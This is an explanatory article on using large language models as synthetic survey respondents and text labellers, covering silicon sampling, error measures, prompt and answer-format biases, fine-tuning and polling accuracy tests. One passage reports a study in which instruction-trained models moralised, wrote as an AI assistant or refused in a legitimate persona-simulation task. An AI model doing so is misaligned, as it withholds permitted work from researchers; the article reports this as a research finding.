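# Large language models as synthetic survey respondents and text labellers: accuracy, bias, outdated knowledge and validation

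## What synthetic respondents and model labellers are, and how their accuracy is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Since 2022, economists, pollsters, market researchers and other social scientists have used LLMs for two jobs that people normally do. In the first, the researcher describes a person and the model, as a "synthetic respondent", answers survey questions as that person might. In the second, called labelling, the model sorts texts into categories in place of a human coder.

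Synthetic respondents and model labellers both rely on an LLM assigning a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". The program draws one of the likely words at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Text placed before a question, such as a description of a person, therefore shifts the answer. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

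A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, and the model contains little or nothing about later events. In an example from Harvard's Ash Center, a model with training data up to September 2021 got the public's answer wrong on a question asked after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The politics had changed in between.

To make a synthetic respondent, a researcher gives a language model a profile, such as "You are a young college-going urban voter with conservative political views" (suggested by Tewari in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*). The researcher then adds a poll question, such as whether the city should close its centre to cars, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". A few thousand different profiles produce a few thousand answers, which together form a synthetic sample, also called a "silicon sample".

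For labelling, the researcher gives the model a codebook, the written rules that human coders would get. For example, if the task is to find news items about content moderation (social media platforms' screening of users' posts), the model should label an article on Facebook's rules for deleting posts "relevant". Codebooks also have to cover ambiguous cases. The codebook used in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) treats a tweet as irrelevant if Twitter has flagged it as disputed, because such a tweet is an instance of moderation but does not discuss it.

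### Why researchers want substitutes

Fewer people answer surveys than before. The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, goes to about 60,000 households a month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines the survey's response rate as completed interviews divided by eligible households (*CPS Response Rates*). The rate fell to 64% in November 2025. According to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, this was the lowest in recent history; several major surveys still reached 70 to 80% in the 2000s. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026) lists lower response rates as a risk to the quality of US jobs data.

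A low response rate does not by itself make a survey wrong, though. Brookings reports little evidence so far that nonresponse has biased the main economic statistics, apart from an upward bias in reported incomes since 2020, for which the Census Bureau has released adjusted weights. The stronger motive for using synthetic respondents is probably to save money and time. Tewari notes that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. One of the simulated studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29. Labelling can also be expensive. Trained research assistants do good work at a high price, while crowd-workers, who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, are cheaper but less reliable on complicated categories.

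Synthetic respondents may save less money than they appear to. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the US pollsters' association AAPOR, note that online panels of real people are already fairly cheap. They also suspect that synthetic answers are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. Several members of the task force work for organisations that interview people, including Gallup and Pew. The task force rates both synthetic respondents and AI labelling as high-risk, but notes that researchers were immediately suspicious of synthetic respondents, while AI tools for processing answers, including labelling tools, spread quickly with comparatively little scrutiny.

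Some people object to synthetic respondents in principle. Tewari argues that a survey is a measuring instrument, and that nobody would trust a thermometer that used an AI model to estimate the patient's temperature. Pollsters at Pew Research Center have tested the method only as an experiment and do not report results from it because, as they explain in the center's *Q&A*, polling means asking real people. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, but it would matter a good deal to a company that only wants to know which of two packages will sell.

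### Origins, 2022 to 2023

Four papers that appeared within about eight months set the pattern for most later work.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, August 2022) proposed rerunning famous experiments with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title (Ms. Olson, Mr. Wagner). Three of the four reruns reproduced the human finding, including a version of Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth asked for estimates of obscure quantities, on which real people's guesses vary widely. With the newer models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 degrees centigrade for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from the extra training that makes models truthful, since older models did not show it.

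Argyle and colleagues turned to election surveys a month later. Their model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Internet text does not represent the voting population, so they could not simply ask the model how Americans vote. They took the background of each real participant in the American National Election Studies (race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and so on), wrote it out as a first-person profile, and had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". In symbols, with V for the vote and B for the background,

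P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The real survey supplies P(B), the mix of backgrounds in the population, and the model supplies only P(V | B), how a person with a given background votes. This procedure is called silicon sampling. It works only as far as the model's P(V | B) is right, a property called algorithmic fidelity.

GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to the survey's. It gave the Republican candidate 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the survey's respondents, 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The largest error was for 2020, the election held after the model's training text ended in 2019. The simulated vote matched the individual respondent's actual vote in 85 to 89% of cases. Many of these votes are easy to predict because the profile already includes party and ideology. Agreement reached 97% among strong partisans but fell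 to 53% among independents in 2020, which is close to chance. Argyle and colleagues expected the model to match groups, not individuals.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) coined the term "homo silicus" in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by analogy with homo economicus, the rational agent of economic theory. One of their simulations reuses a 1986 survey question about whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the original respondents called the increase unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whenever its assigned political profile was left-leaning, and became more tolerant as the profile moved towards "libertarian". Horton and colleagues regard such simulations as cheap pilot studies, closer to theory than to data, whose results must still be confirmed with humans.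 Horton advises Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose site hosts the software for these simulations.

In a paper released in March 2023, Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and found it more accurate than crowd-workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. They measured accuracy as agreement with the trained assistants, on texts where two assistants agreed with each other. Most labelling studies define accuracy similarly, so the human labels are the standard even where they are debatable.

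A 2025 review by Buskirk and colleagues, cited in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), found that silicon sampling accounted for 34% of the papers on LLMs in surveys.

### Measures of error

Studies often use four measures. The first three examples below use a survey in which 50%, 44% and 65% of people agreed with three statements.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
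| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the misses, ignoring their direction | Estimates of 52, 40 and 71 miss by 2, 4 and 6 points, so the MAE is 4 points |
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Square the misses, average them, take the square root; large misses count for more | The same estimates have an RMSE of 4.3 points |
| Correlation | From −1 to 1: how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together | Estimates of 70, 64 and 85 are all 20 points too high, yet the correlation is a perfect 1 |
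| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the gaps between two sets of shares | Real answers split 50/30/20 and synthetic ones 60/35/5: half of 10 + 5 + 15 is 15 points, the share of answers that would have to move |

A high correlation is the most common selling point for synthetic samples, but it does not show whether the estimates are at the right level.

### Three kinds of validity

A synthetic sample can be good in one respect and poor in another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) separates three kinds of validity. Predictive validity means that each synthetic answer matches the answer of the real person behind the profile, which is needed when filling in a missing answer. Distributional validity means that the synthetic answers as a whole have a similar average, spread and shape to the real ones. Substantive validity means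 that an analysis run on the synthetic data, such as a comparison of age groups or countries, gives about the same result as on the real data. A researcher asking whether older people distrust a technology more needs this third kind.

They tested all three on a Eurobarometer survey about artificial intelligence, fielded in the 27 EU countries in spring 2024. They used four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chosen partly because they were cheap and fast enough to run thousands of times. Each model received the detailed profile of a real respondent, including occupation, political interest and trust in institutions, and answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 4. The answers formed three indices, including "General" (broad attitudes to AI, 10,935 people) and "Use" (attitudes to AI in hiring, monitoring, dismissal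 and other workplace decisions, 12,583 people). As a baseline, the team trained conventional statistical models on the real answers. Of these, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best.

| Index | Source | RMSE | Correlation with real answers | Bias of the mean | Spread (real = 1) | Correlation of country means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Random forest | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.48 | – |
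| General | Claude | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| General | GPT | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General | Gemini | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| General | Grok | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| Use | Random forest | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.55 | – |
| Use | Claude | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Use | GPT | 0.73 | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Use | Gemini | 0.71 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
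| Use | Grok | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The LLMs predicted individuals' answers poorly. The published figures imply that the real answers had a standard deviation of about 0.58 on General and 0.65 on Use, so guessing the true average for everyone would give the same RMSEs. Only Claude clearly beat that guess on General, and no LLM did on Use.

GPT had a worse RMSE than Claude on General, but the spread of its answers was much closer to the real spread. This can happen because a synthetic sample with the right average and the right spread has a mean squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real answers, where r is the correlation between the synthetic and real answers. That beats guessing the average only if r is above 0.5, and the best LLM reached 0.40. With correlations this low, a sample has to vary less than the real answers to predict individuals well, as the random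 forest did with about half the real spread.

The synthetic samples were most accurate in how answers related to respondents' characteristics. On General, and on a third index about AI's effects at work, the models put age and education groups in nearly the right order, with correlations of group means mostly above 0.98. But these correlations are based on only a handful of groups, and the models usually exaggerated the gaps between groups. Grok's differences between education groups on General were more than three times the real ones. All the synthetic samples recovered at least seven of the ten respondent characteristics that best predicted the real answers.

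D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call their overall findings "cautiously constructive". They consider synthetic samples useful for exploratory analysis and questionnaire development, but want stronger evidence before anyone uses them to replace respondents or draw conclusions about a population. That assessment seems fair for General but generous for Use, where every model's simulated Europeans were markedly more hostile to workplace AI than real Europeans are. The task was also made easier by long profiles taken from real people, which meant the models never had to work out the make-up of the population themselves.

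Other evidence also suggests that the kinds of validity are separate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites C. Wang and colleagues' analysis of the European Social Survey, in which models recovered almost nothing about individuals under any condition. Success with individuals was also not associated with success on aggregates in that analysis.

### Why a thousand synthetic answers are not a thousand people

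Polls usually come with a margin of error, which covers sampling error, the difference between a sample and the population that arises because chance decides who is in the sample. For a percentage p from n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of people halves it.

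A researcher can put n = 1,000 synthetic answers into the same formula, but the answers are draws from the model, so the margin describes how far their average may lie from the average the model would give if asked an unlimited number of times. It doesn't measure how far the model's average is from the public's. A hundred thousand answers would shrink the margin to 0.3 points, but the average may still be 6 points off, as GPT-3's was for 2020.

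In the Eurobarometer test, the textbook margin of error for a mean of 12,583 synthetic answers on Use is below 0.01 of a scale point, but the models missed by 0.26 to 0.69 points. In the snow-shovel simulation, GPT-4 gave 100 identical answers for about half of the combinations of price and political view, so the formula would give a margin of zero.

Surveys of people also have errors that the margin of error does not cover. For example, young people respond less often and are more often unemployed, so a survey would understate unemployment if statisticians did not reweight the responses. Statisticians use a framework called total survey error to trace such errors to their source. It is built around human respondents, and Rothschild and colleagues place fully synthetic data essentially outside it. Rothschild and colleagues also avoid the phrase "synthetic sample" because the method is "not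 a sampling design".

Researchers can still get a reliable margin of error by comparing the model's answers with real ones. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) limits the number of synthetic answers, because too many make the confidence interval so narrow that it misses the true value. Too few make it too wide to be useful, so the method uses human survey data to find the number at which the intervals contain the true value as often as they should, on average across questions. That number also roughly measures how many human respondents the model is worth. If it is 60, a million synthetic answers give the researcher about as much information as 60 people would. In the paper's experiments, the number varied with both the model and the subject of the survey.

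## Producing synthetic answers: profiles, prompts and answer formats

To produce a synthetic sample, a researcher chooses the profiles, words the question, decides in what form the model should answer, runs the prompt for every profile, and then weights and adds up the answers. Each step involves choices that can move the result a long way. Suppose a city council wants to put the earlier question about closing the centre to cars to its residents. For one resident, the prompt might be:

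> You are a 34-year-old woman. You have a university degree, rent a flat in the suburbs and drive to work. Should the city close its centre to cars? A. Yes. B. No. C. Not sure. Answer with one letter.

### Choosing the profiles

The safest source of profiles is a survey of real people. The woman in the prompt would then be someone who answered an earlier council survey, and the mix of ages, jobs and opinions would be as good as that survey's. Argyle and colleagues took their profiles from surveys, as did D'Ecclesiis and colleagues. This method requires an existing survey, so it is better suited to adding questions to an old survey than to doing without one.

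Census data are the usual alternative. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a two-step version. A program first draws age, gender, education, occupation, income and a few other attributes so that each combination is as common as in the real population. An LLM then expands each set of attributes into a detailed character. Drawing age and income separately would produce far too many rich 19-year-olds. But the US census does not record party or ideology, which are among the best predictors of a vote, and no data support the details that the LLM adds.

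The easiest way to produce profiles is to have the model invent them. A 2026 audit compared 10,138 profiles invented by ten LLMs with US Census figures. The invented populations differed substantially from the real one in age, education and income, and most of the models reused a small pool of popular names. Some models produced a wider range of profiles, close to that of the real population, when they generated them incrementally.

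Invented profiles can also distort the answers. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used six open models to generate about a million profiles and tested them on more than 500 questions. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, one type of profile produced a Democratic sweep, although Donald Trump won the actual election. One profile in the paper describes a liberal, atheist data analyst in Manhattan who earns $185,000 a year. A sample with too many people like this will not resemble the electorate.

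### Wording the question and ordering the options

The council's prompt addresses the model as "you". Argyle and colleagues instead had GPT-3 complete first-person profiles, a format that suits a base model (one without the extra training to follow instructions) because a base model only continues text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) took a third approach in *Survey Response Generation*, telling their models to act as a political scientist who predicts the described person's response.

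The order and labels of the options matter more than one would hope. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without giving them profiles. They measured "A-bias", the tendency to pick whichever option has the letter A:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

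Here k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over different orders of the options. An unbiased model scores zero. All the models had substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer had the most. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could change GPT-2's implied population from mostly men to mostly women. People also tend to favour options at the top of a list, but the models favoured the letter A even when it was further down.

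The standard remedy is to shuffle the options and average the results. The council's question has three options, so there are six possible orders. Suppose a model always answers "A". In the original order, where "A" is "Yes", support for the closure is 100%. Averaged over all six orders, "Yes", "No" and "Not sure" each get a third. Shuffling removes the bias, but the averaged result contains no information about anyone's opinion.

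In the experiment, after shuffling, the base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options whatever the question, even when asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer no. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This also casts doubt on earlier findings that LLMs "represent" particular social groups, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

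Those models answered without a profile, and most are now old. Ahnert and colleagues gave newer models profiles of real respondents and checked whether the answers stayed the same when the options were reversed or had letters instead of words. Among models that had to choose one option, agreement was 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion parameters and 0.49 for those with 7 or 8 billion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the options is therefore still worth the small effort.

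### Choosing the answer format

Researchers can get an answer from the model in three main ways. The first is to ask it to choose one option. The second is to ask it to write a probability for each option, such as "Yes 45%, No 40%, Not sure 15%". The third is to skip the written answer and read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, here "A", "B" and "C", as the next token (a word or piece of a word).

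The same model can produce very different spreads in these formats. Suppose its internal probabilities for the woman in the example are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "No" and 10% for "Not sure", and that the researcher runs her profile 1,000 times. These made-up numbers would give roughly the following results:

| Format | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
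| One option, temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| One option, temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Token probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stated probabilities | 45% | 40% | 15% |

A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours the most likely option, and at 0 the model always chooses that option. Any probabilities the model states in its answer are generated text, so they need not match its internal probabilities.

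Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these formats in 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. They used surveys on the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, plus a Pew survey on social change. For each subgroup, they measured the total variation distance between real and synthetic vote shares. Stated probabilities cut this error by about 22 points for the 2017 German election and 30 points for the 2025 one, compared with token probabilities. Having the model choose one option cut it by 17 and 29 points, respectively. For the US election, neither format differed significantly from token probabilities. On the Pew questions, stated probabilities were slightly better than token probabilities, and a single choice was slightly worse.

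Stated probabilities are thus a sensible default for estimating how a group splits, because people who share a profile do disagree, and this format lets one profile count partly as a "Yes" and partly as a "No". A single choice is more natural for guessing one person's answer, and it did better than token probabilities at this task in all four surveys.

Token probabilities have practical problems too. The model may begin with "My answer is B" instead of "B", so the probabilities for its first word may not show which option it would choose. Some providers also reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. Asking the model to reason before answering did not consistently help. Some market researchers let the model reply in free text and then convert the reply into a rating.

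### Repeating, weighting and adding up

The researcher then runs the prompt for every profile. Running it several times per profile reduces random variation in the results, but not the model's own error. Multiple questions can go into one request or into separate ones. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues sent each profile with all the questions in one request, so that each simulated person answered them in the same context. With separate requests, the model has no record of its earlier answers unless the researcher supplies them.

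Weighting works as in an ordinary poll. Suppose 20% of the council's profiles are under 35, compared with 30% of the city's residents. Each young profile gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5 and each older one 70/80 = 0.875. If 60% of the young and 40% of the older synthetic respondents support the closure, weighting raises total support from 44% to 46%. This corrects the mix of people but not their answers, so if 75% of real young residents support the closure, the weighted total will still be based on the synthetic 60%.

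### Machine bias and the effect of instruction training

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found that LLMs' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied too little, and that the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. They call this pattern "machine bias". It differs from the consistent lean towards particular groups, such as educated liberals, that critics of synthetic respondents often describe. A constant lean would be fairly easy to correct, but if the bias changes with the topic, a correction learned from questions about immigration may make answers about traffic worse.

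D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Eurobarometer test. Gemini's answers were almost exactly right on general attitudes to AI, too negative on specific workplace uses, and 0.15 points too favourable on AI's effects at work. GPT's errors also changed direction. Grok's answers, however, were too negative on all three, so some models do lean consistently one way on related topics.

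Instruction training probably causes at least some of the bias and low variance. A base model learns to match the whole distribution of human text, including prejudiced and bad-tempered writing. Further training then steers the model towards answers that its developers or their raters prefer. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-trained versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Four of its six authors had also worked on the original silicon sampling paper.

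In the first experiment, each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, and asked for that person's opinion of it. Given the same prompts, the base models moralised in about 1% of answers and the trained models in about 40%. The trained models also wrote as an AI assistant instead of as the person in about two thirds of their answers. Instructing them not to do this reduced the share to about a quarter, but outright refusals became more common. Although a third of the prompts described a person who disliked the group, only 9% of the trained models' answers were negative about it, even when told not to write as an AI assistant, compared with about a third of the base models' answers.

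The second experiment compared the models' answers with those of real respondents. The models received the profiles of 1,322 Americans and had to list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Refusals almost disappeared. The trained models followed the format better, while most base models kept writing after the four words. Compared with the real respondents, the base models were too negative and the trained models too positive. The respondents described Republicans more negatively than Democrats. The base models reproduced this gap, but it was much smaller in the trained models' answers.

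Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better. Their tests as a whole support this, but a researcher who studies hostility between groups has good reason to distrust an instruction-trained model. Instruction training may also explain the poor results with token probabilities, because it makes those probabilities match the model's original training text less closely.

### How far the settings change the result

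Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured what happens when a researcher varies several reasonable choices at once. One of the two tests reran a study by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 filled in each of eleven survey answers from the respondent's other answers. Argyle's team had compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the real and the synthetic data, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of associations.

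Cummins repeated this for 500 respondents with 66 combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and profile length. Fifty-three combinations gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The best one used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, at a temperature of 1.5. A researcher who tried only one combination could have reported either success or failure, depending on which one they chose.

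The other test measured the correlation between two attitudes, belief in a just world and racial preference, across 252 combinations. The real value was 0.26, and the synthetic ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one set-up, GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. The synthetic errors are less serious than this range suggests, because only 85 real people had answered both scales and their correlation is itself imprecise. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlation in one half typically differed from that in the other by 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the synthetic samples.

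To test whether settings chosen on some human data can be relied on afterwards, Cummins picked the best combination on half of the real respondents and tried it on the other half. With 85 people it failed badly, with the error rising from 0.003 to 0.38. With 500 people the chosen combination held up well, going from 0.88 to 0.80. But settings that work for one purpose may not work for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full profiles performed best in the rerun of Argyle and colleagues' study, but beat only about a quarter of the combinations on the two attitude scales.

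Other evidence on settings is mixed. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, compared millions of simulated answers with the European Social Survey and found that the prompt strongly affected both bias and variability. But D'Ecclesiis and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for three models and saw little change. Their results average several answers per person over more than 10,000 people, which probably smooths out much of the randomness. Fixed settings do not guarantee repeatable results, because companies update their hosted models and the same prompt can give different answers a few months later.

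Cummins recommends choosing the target and the measure of success in advance, then publishing the results for all plausible settings. Readers should, it seems, expect at least this much, since the extra runs cost little.

### Whether richer profiles help

Longer demographic profiles help in some cases. For the two attitude scales, they improved the ranking of individuals, although the best correlation with real scores was only 0.40. They were less useful for finding the relationship between the scales. On that task, the seven combinations that most often beat the human benchmark used little or no demographic information. In the rerun of Argyle and colleagues' study, five of the ten best combinations used full profiles and five used shortened ones.

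The kind of detail in a profile seems to matter more than the amount. *United in Diversity?* gave three LLMs the backgrounds of 26,000 eligible voters and asked how each voter would behave in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The predictions largely failed, and their limited accuracy depended on detailed information about the voters' attitudes. For the council, knowing that the woman drives to work is probably more useful than a page about her childhood, particularly if an LLM invented the page.

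Relevant facts help only if the model uses them well. The random forest predicted better than the LLMs, which showed that the Eurobarometer profiles contained more information than the LLMs used.

### Fine-tuning on survey data

Fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on real survey answers. In the simplest version, each training example pairs a profile with one question, and training adjusts the model towards the answers that people gave. The model can then learn what share of a group picks each option, but not which answers tend to come from the same person. It might correctly predict that 70% of people are satisfied with their lives and 70% are happy, yet produce far too many synthetic respondents who are satisfied but unhappy.

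*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) combines two fine-tuned models. The first predicts the share of respondents who give each answer to a single question. The second is trained on complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's previous ones, and it generates 16 candidate questionnaires per profile. The method then reweights whole questionnaires until their totals match the shares from the first model.

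Here is a made-up example. The first model puts both satisfaction and happiness at 70%, while the candidate questionnaires put both at 60%.

| Pair of answers | Answered separately | Candidates | Candidates after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and happy | 49% | 50% | 61% |
| Satisfied, not happy | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Happy, not satisfied | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Neither | 9% | 30% | 21% |

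After reweighting, both totals are 70% and the answers remain strongly linked. Answering the questions separately also gets the totals right, but it gives 42% of people a mismatched pair instead of 18%.

The main test used a 21-question scale on personal values from the European Social Survey. The models trained on 9 of the questions and then answered the other 12. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The first two columns use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The last column gives the error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly people's answers to related questions correlate.

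| Method | Single questions | Combinations of answers | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned on single questions | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned on questions in a fixed sequence | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.08 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning on single questions cut the error on unseen questions by about two thirds. Adding the whole-questionnaire model did not reduce this error further, but it brought the combinations of answers much closer to the real ones. When the countries were also new to the model, the combined method's error on single questions rose to 0.038, still half that of the model without fine-tuning.

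When the training set had 1,000 respondents instead of 28,268, training reduced the error on single questions only from 0.073 to 0.054, but it reduced the error on combinations of answers from 0.131 to 0.022. Training on a small survey apparently improves the model's estimates of which answers go together much more than its estimates of how common each answer is, which is what pollsters usually want to know.

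These gains may not carry over to a new topic, because the unseen questions came from the same values scale as the training questions. The experiments also covered only two small models. Even the combined method's error of 0.024 is more than three times the 0.007 difference between two random samples of real respondents. Fine-tuning also uses up real answers that a researcher could instead use to correct the model's estimates directly.

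## Estimating how a whole population would answer

A topline is the percentage of a whole population that gives a particular answer, such as the share of American adults who approve of the president. Estimating toplines is the most common use of synthetic samples. Errors about individual people can cancel out in a topline, so this also looks like the easiest use. The best synthetic samples have come within about two percentage points of real surveys on a couple of questions that pollsters ask constantly, but they have missed by much more on most other questions.

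*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 30 September 2026) tested whether digital twins, which are synthetic respondents modelled on individual real people, could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. It concluded that synthetic surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood". The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also made some answers look nearly universal when real opinion was more divided.

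Verasight, a company that sells access to a panel of human respondents, has published a detailed series of tests since 2025. It has a commercial interest in the results, but its reports include prompts, question wordings and errors, so readers can judge much of the work for themselves.

### The Verasight tests

For the first test, Verasight polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025, wrote a profile of each from their demographic and political answers, and had several models answer for them. Two standard questions asked whether people approve of Donald Trump and which party's candidate they would vote for in the next congressional election (the "generic ballot"). The models missed by between 4 and 23 points on these, according to the summary quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The often-cited figure of "about four points" is therefore the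 best model's result. On a third question, about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the synthetic sample put the wrong side ahead.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, tried to improve on this, starting from GPT-4o, the best model in the first test. They then told it to reason step by step and gave it each person's real voting record, switched to GPT-5, and finally added the person's actual opinion of Trump's tariffs.

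The best set-up came within one point on the generic ballot but did worst on Trump approval, where plain GPT-4o with the original profile was still the most accurate. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, GPT-5 with all the extra information missed by 11.3 points. A pollster who tunes a prompt until it reproduces the last election therefore has little reason to trust that prompt on immigration.

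Verasight had chosen all of these questions itself. In December 2025 it invited pollsters and market researchers to send in their own, and put them to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports an average error of 14.5 points on the 52 questions that allowed a single answer. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

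These average errors are large relative to the shares being estimated. The 52 questions had 305 answer options, or about six each, so the average option had a real share of only about 17%. An average error of 14.5 points per option implies that about 43% of the synthetic answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones.

### The strongest version, June 2026

Verasight then tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) call the synthetic respondents digital twins, although none copies a single person's opinions. Each starts as the record of an adult citizen in the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. To add political views, the team trained statistical models on about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews and used them to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote,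 view of their own finances and main source of news.

The team gave 1,000 such profiles to GPT-5.4, which reasoned about each person and then assigned a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions. The team then weighted the profiles to match the census on demographics and Verasight's interviews on politics, and compared the totals with the interviewees' answers.

The average error was 6.6 points. The table shows ten of the 16 questions. Its last column gives the total variation distance, calculated from the published errors as half the mean error times the number of options.

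| Question | Options | Mean absolute error (points) | Answers that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress (generic ballot) | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of tax money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
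| Would you consider a third-party candidate? | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| How much have you heard about the strike in Venezuela? | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

To see how much error an ordinary poll would have, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from their interviews and measured how much each sample differed from the full results. The synthetic poll's error was close to this level on the first two questions but not on the others.

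The design probably helped on those first two questions, because the interviews that supplied the "correct" answers also supplied the mix of Democrats, Republicans and past Trump voters in the synthetic sample. By the report's estimate, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote, so once the partisan mix is right, the LLM has little room for error. An ordinary regression trained on the same interviews would be a natural baseline and might do just as well.

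The method is also fairly expensive. The 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, although a company could use them for many synthetic polls.

Errors are also larger for groups within the sample than for the sample as a whole. The average error was 6.6 points overall, but between 10 and 14 points for Democrats, Republicans and independents taken separately. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

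### More respondents and newer models

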